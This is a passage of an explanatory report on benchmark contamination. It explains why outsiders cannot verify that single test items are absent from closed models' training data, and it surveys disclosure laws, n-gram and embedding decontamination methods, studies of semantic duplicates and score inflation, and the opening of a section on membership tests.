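# Why benchmark items cannot be checked against the training data of closed language models, and how benchmark builders can limit memorisation

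## Benchmarks, training data and what developers disclose

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called benchmark items, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do and to compare models. Each item consists of a prompt, a correct answer and any material the prompt refers to, such as a figure, table, passage or code repository. This material is called the item's asset.

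Researchers treat a benchmark score as a measure of ability, which assumes that the model did not learn from the items beforehand. This assumption has become hard to defend because developers train language models on trillions of words, many of them from the public web, where benchmark builders also publish their items. Builders can seldom find out whether a particular item was in a particular model's training data. The developers of the most widely used models do not release the data, so outsiders cannot search it, and statistical tests on the models' outputs do not settle the question for a single item. Builders can still change their items so that earlier exposure helps less, by normalising wording and format, making new assets instead of copying existing ones, and drawing items from several sources. How much these changes help depends on how items get into training data.

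In an invented example, a national statistics office publishes a yearly labour market report as a PDF. The report includes a line chart of the unemployment rate in three regions, North, Coast and Inland, from 2012 to 2023. A builder copies the chart into a benchmark on chart reading and asks in which year unemployment on the Coast first fell below unemployment in the North. The options are 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2020, and the answer is 2018. In the original report, a sentence under the chart mentions the crossing and its year, and the office also offers the underlying figures as a spreadsheet. The builder then puts the benchmark, including the answers, in a public repository.

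### How an item reaches a training corpus

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers train it in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these stages for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. Post-training then improves the model on selected tasks, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a verifier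 scores the outcomes, and the developer updates the model to favour successful attempts. Each stage has its own data, and a test item can enter the data at any stage.

The most direct way for a benchmark item to enter training data is through the benchmark's own file. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) describe an early case in which C4, a web corpus that developers used to pretrain several language models, contained the test portions of several benchmarks, which a crawler had picked up from GitHub. For the chart item, such a file would put the question, the options and the correct answer into the training data together. Sainz and colleagues treat exposure of the test answers as the most harmful kind, and consider an experiment on a model exposed this way completely invalid.

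An item can also leak when the benchmark itself does not. Sainz and colleagues use the term raw text contamination for cases where a model trains on the material from which a builder made the items, before anyone added questions or labels. Datasets built from Wikipedia are one of their examples. The labour market report would be another, and a serious one because its text contains the answer, so the chart item would be exposed even if the builder never released the benchmark file. A builder's instructions for human annotators are another source of leaks, because they are often on the open web with worked examples, even where the dataset is private.

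Training data can also contain copies and retellings of a benchmark item, for example when a newspaper reprints the chart, a student posts the question on a forum with a worked answer, or a research paper shows the item as an illustration. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists exact inclusion, near-duplicates and derivative content as forms of overlap between test items and training data. Derivative content includes semantic duplicates, which are training texts that use different words to pose the same problem as a test item, or a broader problem that contains it.

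Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by models, adds many more of these retellings. K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, describes a pipeline that translated English documents, most of them from a web corpus, into Indian languages. The full collection covers 22 languages and about 2.83 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used only a small part of it for its own model and is releasing the rest for other developers. It instructed the translating model to preserve facts, mathematical expressions and code, so a test question in one of the English documents would appear in Hindi or Tamil with the same content but without the original wording. Models trained on a test can also pass on what they learned to other models. In 2023, Sainz and colleagues were worried about small models that imitate a larger one with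 clear signs of contamination.

Testing a model can itself expose benchmark items, because anyone who runs a benchmark through a chat product sends the items to the developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs.

Developers try to keep test items out of training data, with mixed results. Sainz and colleagues collected examples from OpenAI's earlier models, which are known only because OpenAI chose to report them. A bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. Parts of the benchmark BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training set by accident, enough that OpenAI gave up evaluating the model on it. OpenAI also deliberately included parts of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K,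 to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning.

### Contamination, memorisation and inflation

Contamination, memorisation and inflation are distinct. Contamination means that a model's training data includes a test item or material that gives away its answer. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce or use a specific training text. Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that comes from exposure to the test rather than from the ability the test is supposed to measure.

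An item's presence in the training data does not guarantee that the model has memorised it, and memorisation does not guarantee a higher score. The labour market report may be in a corpus and leave no usable trace in the model. Or the model may be able to recite the sentence about 2018 but also be able to read the year off the chart, in which case memorisation does not raise its score. It is also unsafe to infer that a benchmark was absent from training because a model fails to reproduce it. Sainz and colleagues raised the question of whether that inference holds and left it open.

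A benchmark builder who calls an item clean is claiming that it is not in the model's training data. The evidence an outsider can use to check that claim depends on what the developer has released.

### Three kinds of release

A closed-weight model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is one that outsiders can use only through an interface, by sending prompts and reading the answers. Some providers also choose to return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens.

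Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. An outsider can then run the model, compute log-probabilities for any text and train it further, but none of this reveals the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that most frontier developers withhold their data even when they release weights, and K2 Team make the same observation about the open-weight models that compete with theirs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a resulting problem for research on reinforcement learning, where many experiments start from open-weight models with undisclosed pretraining and mid-training data. If the mid-training data contained the test, spurious rewards (ones that do not track correct answers) can raise the score as much as true rewards do. A researcher without the data may then wrongly credit the training method with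 the improvement.

Fully open models come with their training data. Ettinger and colleagues, who built Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, released the exact data mixes for each stage of base-model training, the larger pools behind them (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone), the post-training datasets and the code. A benchmark builder can search all of it for the labour market report. K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints (saved states of the models during training). They list their pretraining datasets for download, but for mid-training and post-training they refer users to pipelines that can regenerate the data. If a pipeline uses a model to generate text, a second run may produce different wording, so failing to find the report in the regenerated data is weaker evidence that it was absent from training than a failed search of the original data would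 be.

Some releases fall in between. NVIDIA published pretraining and post-training datasets along with the weights of the two Nemotron 3.5 models. But it started the larger one from the weights of an earlier model, then trained it for a further trillion tokens to match the outputs of a still bigger model. A builder who wanted to rule out that the larger Nemotron model had been influenced by the chart item would also have to search the training data of the earlier model and the bigger one.

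| | Closed-weight | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen 3, GLM-5.2 | Olmo 3, K2-Horizon |
| Answers to prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities for any text | Only if the provider offers them | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | General description | Usually a general description | Available to search |

Fully open models are valuable for studying contamination, but their training data cannot show a benchmark builder whether another model was trained on a given item. If the chart item is absent from Olmo 3's data, it may still be in the data of GPT-6 Astra, whose developer assembled a different corpus. For closed-weight models and most open-weight ones, builders have only the developer's own description of the training data.

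### What developers must disclose

Two laws now require such descriptions. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers open-source releases too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers all stages from pretraining to post-training.

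The template is deliberately coarse. For text, the provider ticks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must name only "large" publicly available datasets, meaning those that each make up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content. For material it crawled itself, the provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Licensed, private and synthetic data need only brief or general descriptions. The template has no field for reporting the removal of benchmark items.

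The Commission says that providers need not disclose the specific works they used, because trade secrets must be protected and the Act calls only for a summary. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees compliance, will not check whether a provider used a particular piece of content. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

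Several summaries appeared shortly before enforcement started. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

Compliance is patchy. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a framework for grading the summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, publishes such grades. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the summary for DeepSeek-V4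 a D+ and lists the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as still under evaluation.

California's law, AB 2013, requires less. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law lists twelve points for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (general ranges are allowed), the period of collection and whether the developer used synthetic data. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022.

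OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how little such a summary can contain. It covers all the company's systems in a handful of paragraphs, listing publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens" and dates the start of collection to about 2018. It names no dataset and refers readers to OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, for further information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

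Even this much disclosure may not survive, because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law on constitutional grounds, arguing among other things that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported at the end of November that a district judge had refused in March to suspend the law, and that a federal appeals court had heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later. The law remains in force for now, but even a victory for California would not help benchmark builders much, because the statute does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

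### Why a general description cannot settle one item

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is a good test because it is recent and follows the European template section by section. The builder of the chart item might read it to find out whether the labour market report was in the training data.

Much of the summary suggests that the training data included a statistics office's PDF, because such a file fits what OpenAI describes. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, including diagrams. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. OpenAI's own crawler also collected material from about March 2013 to May 2026, and the sources include government and institutional content.

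The summary "Public web data up to May 2026" describes the pool from which a developer drew, so a benchmark builder cannot use it to tell whether a statistics office's report was in the training corpus. The crawler may never have fetched the PDF, or the office may have blocked the crawler through robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what to leave alone. OpenAI also applied quality filters and removed duplicates, and either step could have discarded the report or kept a newspaper's copy of the chart in its place.

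Searching Common Crawl directly would help the builder only a little. Common Crawl issues new snapshots periodically, and OpenAI does not specify which ones it used. The AI Accountability Lab complains that the summaries it has examined also omit the snapshot date, so nobody can work out which web documents a developer had. Even if the builder found the report in a snapshot, the filters might have removed it from the training data. If the builder found nothing, they still could not check OpenAI's own crawl, the data from unnamed partners, the tasks that vendors and professionals wrote for the company, or the synthetic text from earlier GPT models.

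The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A list of domains would narrow down the possible sources, but the builder still could not tell whether a particular document was used. If the statistics office's domain were listed, that would show only that OpenAI had used something from the site, out of perhaps thousands of documents. If it were not listed, OpenAI might still have used the site, because the list covers only the top tenth of domains.

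The threshold for naming datasets has the same weakness. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of publicly available text datasets, a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. A benchmark of 1,000 items at 200 tokens each comes to 200,000 tokens, which is 1.5 million times smaller, so no reporting rule built around the bulk of a corpus will reveal it.

The Commission does recommend that, where a domain is not on a provider's list, the provider tell rightsholders on request whether it scraped their content from that domain and trained on it. A benchmark builder who hosts original items on their own site might make such a request. However, the mechanism is voluntary, and the answer would cover only the builder's site, not copies elsewhere.

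Dates look more promising. If OpenAI stopped collecting data in August 2026, an item written that October cannot be in the corpus, at least not word for word. This is the best reason for writing new items, but it relies on the developer's date, and OpenAI's wording is loose. The summary refers to datasets from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". A later date also protects only what is new in the item. If a question written in October asks about a chart published in 2024, the chart and the answer both predate the cutoff.

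Builders also cannot confirm from scores that old source material stayed out of training. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models on them. Accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher for papers that came out after a model's cutoff date, although it should have been lower if exposure to a paper helped. When the researchers blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. In a similar test on abstracts from an earlier benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 45.1% before the cutoff to 41.5% after it. The way a builder phrases the questions can therefore hide the effect of the date, so steady accuracy across the cutoff does not show that the source was missing from the training data.

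### The argument in three premises

The case against declaring single items clean can now be put compactly:

1. To declare an existing item clean for a given model, a builder needs either the training corpus, in order to search it, or a valid test on the model itself.
2. Outsiders do not have the corpus of closed-weight models, or of most open-weight models.
3. No available test on a model's outputs is reliable for single items.

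If all three hold, no outsider can show that such an item is uncontaminated for those models. A builder can sometimes show that an item is contaminated, however. Sainz and colleagues report that ChatGPT generated portions of well-known benchmarks when prompted for them, and a long verbatim recitation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. A model's failure to recite an item is not strong evidence that the item was absent.

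The third premise is the most open to revision because it describes the current state of a technique. Researchers have developed many membership tests, which are statistical tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data. A test that worked on single short texts would overturn the conclusion for every model it applied to.

The second premise depends on developers' choices. Sainz and colleagues urged them to let researchers query pretraining data, which would answer many questions without a full release. Neither the European template nor the California statute requires this access. A developer could also run the search itself and publish the result, as some do for well-known benchmarks, but the benchmark builder would have to trust both the result and the method.

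Searching the corpus requires access to it, but how reliable the search is also depends on the method. In the chart example, a search for the exact wording of the question would find the benchmark file but miss the sentence in the labour market report, the spreadsheet, and a Tamil translation of either.

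## How matching test items against a corpus works, and what it misses

Researchers usually check a corpus for test items by searching for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that a document and an item share. For example, "first fall below" is a 3-gram. The search needs little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens and reliably finds verbatim copies, but it misses most texts that pose the same problem in different words.

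### Finding a shared run of words

Suppose the chart item asks: "In which year did unemployment on the Coast first fall below unemployment in the North?" A typical search has six steps:

1. **Tokenise.** The program puts all text into a standard form and splits it into words or tokens. The pipeline in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, unifies character encodings, converts everything to lower case and drops very common words such as "the".
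2. **Index.** It cuts each benchmark item into overlapping n-grams and stores them in a lookup table that leads from each n-gram back to the item. The chart question has 15 words, which gives eight 8-grams or three 13-grams.
3. **Find a shared run.** It moves through every training document and looks up each n-gram in the table.
4. **Extend.** After a hit, it lengthens the match word by word until the two texts diverge.
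5. **Score.** It calculates how much of the item the match covers.
6. **Remove.** If the score passes a threshold, the developer deletes the document from the training data.

The table applies this search to five texts that a corpus might contain.

| Text in the corpus | Longest run shared with the question | Shares an 8-gram | Shares a 13-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own file | 15 words | Yes | Yes |
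| Light edit: "What year did unemployment on the Coast first fall below the rate in the North?" | 9 words | Yes | No |
| Sentence in the labour market report: "In 2018 unemployment on the Coast dropped below the northern rate for the first time." | 4 words | No | No |
| Paraphrase: "When did the jobless rate for Coast first drop under the rate for North?" | 2 words | No | No |
| Tamil translation of the question | None | No | No |

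A shared 8-gram does not always lead to removal. In the light edit, the match covers nine of the question's 15 words, so a strict threshold would leave the document in place. The paraphrase never reaches the scoring step, and neither does the sentence in the report, even though that sentence gives away the answer. A search for 4-grams would find it, but would also flag every other document containing the words "unemployment on the Coast".

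Matching can also miss short items. If a developer drops common words first, the chart question shrinks to about eight words and has no 13-gram left to match. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a report on small models that make classification decisions, notes that five of its 231 public test items were too short even for an 8-gram check. The search also misses the chart itself, because the program compares only text.

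### From the GPT-3 rule to current filters

In 2020, OpenAI compared GPT-3's training data with benchmarks by looking for shared 13-grams. For GPT-4, it looked for a shared string of 50 characters, which is about eight words of ordinary English. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several later variants. One scores an item by the proportion of its n-grams that appear in the training data. Another allows a few mismatched tokens within a match, so a copy is still found if one word has been changed.

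These settings affect the results so much that figures from different teams are hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites the GPT-3 analysis and a study of the web corpus C4, which used different n-gram lengths and normalised the text differently. Current filters differ just as widely. *MiST* (2026), which covers models for cybersecurity, removes any training sample that shares a single 13-gram with the benchmark data. This rule removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples. Most of these were synthetic texts that cited the same catalogue identifiers for attacks and software vulnerabilities as the benchmark prompts, so the filter probably discarded a good deal of harmless material. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, uses a looser rule. It takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops a training sample only if the sample contains at least half of them.

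The Allen Institute for AI used its matching tool, decon, for Olmo 3. Decon gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones, so a stock phrase such as "which of the following" adds little to a score. It also requires short items to match more closely than long ones. K2 Team adapted decon for their own models, as *K2-Horizon* describes. They raised the minimum run from five tokens to eight and split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. A document that copies the whole item therefore scores higher than one that copies only the question. K2 Team removed every document that scored 0.85 or more.

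The filter found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and about 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies. Two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of all matches. K2 Team scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Documents that matched only other benchmarks stayed in the data, and benchmarks too new for the list were not checked at all. K2 Team also say that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items.

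Developers also remove duplicate documents, but that does not remove test items. Ettinger and colleagues discarded 66% of their filtered web documents as exact duplicates but kept one copy of each, so one copy of a leaked benchmark file would remain.

### Searching open corpora from outside

Anyone can run a similar search on a public corpus. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the percentage of each benchmark's items that it counts as "dirty" in several open corpora, including individual snapshots of Common Crawl. The percentage can vary widely between snapshots. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.7% in snapshot 2025-18, 74.2% in 2025-21 and 7.3% in 2025-26. Presumably the 2025-21 snapshot included a page or file containing most of the test, and the other two did not. A benchmark builder who doesn't know which snapshots a developer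 used cannot tell which figure applies.

The system relies on exact matches, so it can report a low figure even when the corpus contains paraphrases of the test items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that also accepts similar words in place of identical ones and can search trillions of tokens. In one test of such tools, GPT-5.4 paraphrased sentences from a collection of 10,000 web documents, and the researchers tried to find the document each paraphrase came from. Exact search ranked the right document first in 65.5% of cases, and an earlier version of SoftMatcha did so in 74.5%. Exact search did this well partly because the collection was small. A fragment of three or four words that survives paraphrasing may be unique among 10,000 documents, but it will recur many times among billions.

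### Searching by meaning

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues found that n-gram search often missed rephrased test items, although training on such items still raised scores. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Searching for paraphrases by comparing embeddings flagged many texts that were merely on the same topic. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist similar training samples for each test item, and had a strong language model judge whether each sample rephrased the item.

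*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a pipeline of this kind that NVIDIA now runs. The pipeline reduces each training sample to its problem statement and compares that statement with every benchmark question by shared n-grams and embedding similarity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then classifies the closest pairs. It can label a sample as a direct copy, a paraphrase, or a problem that gives away the answer or the method, and it rates how unfair an advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA removed samples with a high rating.

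To test the pipeline, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways and mixed them with unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. N-gram overlap alone found only about a quarter of the altered questions. Using all its signals, the pipeline caught at least 93% of paraphrases and 79% of translations on both benchmarks, but only 65% to 74% of questions that a model had rewritten in more general terms.

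These are good results, and the pipeline would probably catch the paraphrase of the chart question if it appeared as a training prompt. However, NVIDIA describes using the pipeline only on post-training data, and the labour market report would most likely enter during pretraining. The pipeline also scores only problem statements. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, which matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks it checked. Some were Chinese translations of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which shared almost no n-grams with the originals.

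Training a model on translated test items can raise its score in the original language. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. Accuracy rose for all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. The comparison models received no extra Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain may have come from additional practice rather than exposure to the test questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage.

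The simplest precaution is to remove test items before translating a corpus, while the wording still matches. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes doing this for a controlled experiment with web text in 36 languages, but the released corpus was not filtered this way. It therefore contains translations of any test items that were in the English sources, and developers who use it cannot detect them with an English n-gram filter.

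### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

All of these evaluations use alterations that researchers made themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead looked for semantic duplicates that were already in a real corpus. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They call training on such items "soft contamination".

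They computed embeddings for a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training text and for all of its Instruct model's post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of texts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the pairs Flash flagged.

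Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest 100 matches. So did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some true duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

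The judge may also have overcounted duplicates. When the researchers compared its decisions with their own labels, it had called 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs duplicates. At that rate, a set of 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time, so the 100% figure depends on the second review having removed most such errors. But when the researchers counted only the closest match, which gives false duplicates much less chance to accumulate, coverage of MBPP was already about 90%. Coverage of CodeForces by the same count was 28%.

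The researchers then ran standard decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The test is somewhat harsh because the pairs come from a corpus that the Olmo team had already filtered, which may have removed the easiest duplicates. The test also did not include a pipeline like NVIDIA's, which uses a language model as judge. Such a pipeline would very likely do better, but it would still depend on the similarity search to shortlist the right pairs.

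Spiesberger and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The model scored 28.4% before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it, and the researchers think training on the test puzzles probably explains the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. An n-gram search of the dataset for those puzzles would have found the copies, so preventing the error did not require a better matching method.

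### What the duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. In the table, "trained half" means the items whose copies or duplicates the model was fine-tuned on.

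| | MuSR (murder mysteries) | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| After exact copies: trained half / other half | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| After semantic duplicates: trained half / other half | 87.5% / 87.9% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Control benchmark, before / after semantic duplicates | 28.3% / 29.8% | 50.1% / 49.3% | 55.3% / 67.0% |

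The MuSR duplicates here are the most heavily altered of three versions, and the ZebraLogic ones are paraphrases. On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and they helped equally on items that had no duplicate in the training data. The researchers call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on texts similar to MuSR items but not duplicates of them barely changed the score, so exposure to the general topic does not explain the gain.

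The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and a version combining paraphrasing, reordering and substitution lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Many of the supposedly unseen ZebraLogic puzzles had been in Olmo 3's original training data. On MBPP, semantic duplicates also raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks more like a general improvement in programming. The MuSR control is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it, so a real improvement in reasoning might not show.

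Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples, which they estimate to be a natural rate. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half of MuSR was higher than in a clean run by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3 8B. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean run got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

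The estimated rate is open to question because it comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble a lot of other code, and because the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR itself in the Olmo data they searched. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of duplicates per item can raise scores, but it does not show that MuSR scores are inflated in practice.

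The gain also extended to items without duplicates, which is the most awkward result for anyone checking items one at a time. A builder could search the whole corpus, find no match for an item, and still get an inflated score on it because the training data included duplicates of other items from the same benchmark.

### Contamination or legitimate learning

The results of matching depend on what counts as a duplicate, which Spiesberger and colleagues define broadly. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. A programmer who turns each 0 into 1 and each 1 into −1 can solve the exercise with the same algorithm, so the pair counts as a duplicate. But this is a textbook algorithm, and many people would say that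 a model that learned it from one problem and applied it to another had learned to program.

Pairs like this are common. When the researchers sorted their duplicates by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs had the same algorithm but a different problem statement. About 27% and 30%, respectively, were restatements, paraphrases or translations of the test problem, including translations into other programming languages. A narrower definition of a duplicate would therefore lower the headline figures, but these percentages do not show by how much, because they count pairs and one test item can have many.

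Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that developers may reasonably want to cover all common tasks in training, and that a model that has practised a task is still useful for it. They reply that developers who do this should say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate. They add that even very good interpolation between practised tasks may not amount to handling new ones. They also warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is illusory.

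The fairest way to separate contamination from legitimate practice is by what the benchmark is supposed to measure. MBPP tests elementary programming, so it is hard to object if a model has seen other exercises on flattening a list. A CodeForces problem mainly tests whether the solver can find the key idea, so a training problem that supplies the idea removes much of the difficulty. The chart item is supposed to test chart reading, so practice on other line charts is legitimate preparation. But the sentence that gives 2018 as the answer lets a model skip the chart, and counts as contamination under any definition.

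### When developers run the check themselves

A good report of a developer's own search for test items in its training data is better evidence than any public summary of that data. *IronLLM* (2026), on compact models for devices such as robots, describes a search that used both n-grams and embeddings. The developers removed the overlapping items from their test sets and compared scores on the original and cleaned versions. Most differences were within 2.5 points. This limits how much the overlaps they found can have affected scores, but the comparison cannot show the effect of items whose duplicates the search missed, because those items are in both versions.

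A report of this kind tells readers which method the developer used and, if detailed, which data and benchmarks the check covered. Even a careful report leaves gaps. *Rufus-Air* describes a second search using embeddings for the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, with a manual review of the closest matches, and concedes that these filters cannot rule out all leakage. Its check covers the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the starting model. *Our Own Jev* used a teacher model to label its training data and notes that this model may have seen the benchmark, which the developers could not measure.

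Outsiders also have to trust that the developer searched all the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 items (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data. The developers' script had checked the other sources but skipped the one containing the overlap, because they assumed they were using it only for evaluation. Removing the affected items changed individual scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. *Our Own Jev* describes a public training corpus whose author withdrew 1,994 rows based on another benchmark's test documents. The developers had taken their copy three days earlier, so the released model had trained on those rows.

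These developers found and reported the problems themselves. Outsiders found the ZebraLogic copies because Olmo 3's data were public. A similar mistake in a closed model's data could go unnoticed indefinitely. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the procedures disclosed for nine model releases, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method they could identify compared strings of text. Google mentioned a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but did not say how it worked.

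A developer cannot search for a private benchmark's items unless the builder hands them over, which gives the developer an advance copy of the test. The builder cannot then verify that the developer deletes the file or keeps it away from the people who assemble training data. A pipeline like NVIDIA's would also send the questions to a language model, possibly one that another company runs. To submit items to Infini-gram mini, the builder must upload them or point to a public dataset, and the service publishes the results.

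A builder could reduce the exposure by submitting a random sample of items and then retiring them. This would give an estimate of how much of the benchmark overlaps with the corpus, but it would not show whether any item still in use does. The builder could also submit hashed n-grams, which are codes computed from runs of words, instead of readable text. The developer could search its corpus for the same codes, but this would find only shared wording. Embedding search and language model judges, which can detect paraphrases, need the text of the question. A builder would therefore need access to the corpus to look for paraphrases without revealing the items.

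## Testing whether one document was in the training data

A benchmark builder who cannot search a model's training data can still run a membership test, which uses the model to estimate whether a text was in that data. If such a test were reliable for single benchmark items, the third premise of the argument against declaring items clean would be false. Researchers have mostly tried these tests on documents far longer than a benchmark item. Even on those documents, the tests miss most texts that were in the training data unless they also flag many that were not.

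### Two kinds of error

A membership test is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model f without the text x, and the alternative is that the training data included x. The tester computes a score T(f, x) and rejects the null hypothesis if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Two error rates describe the test:

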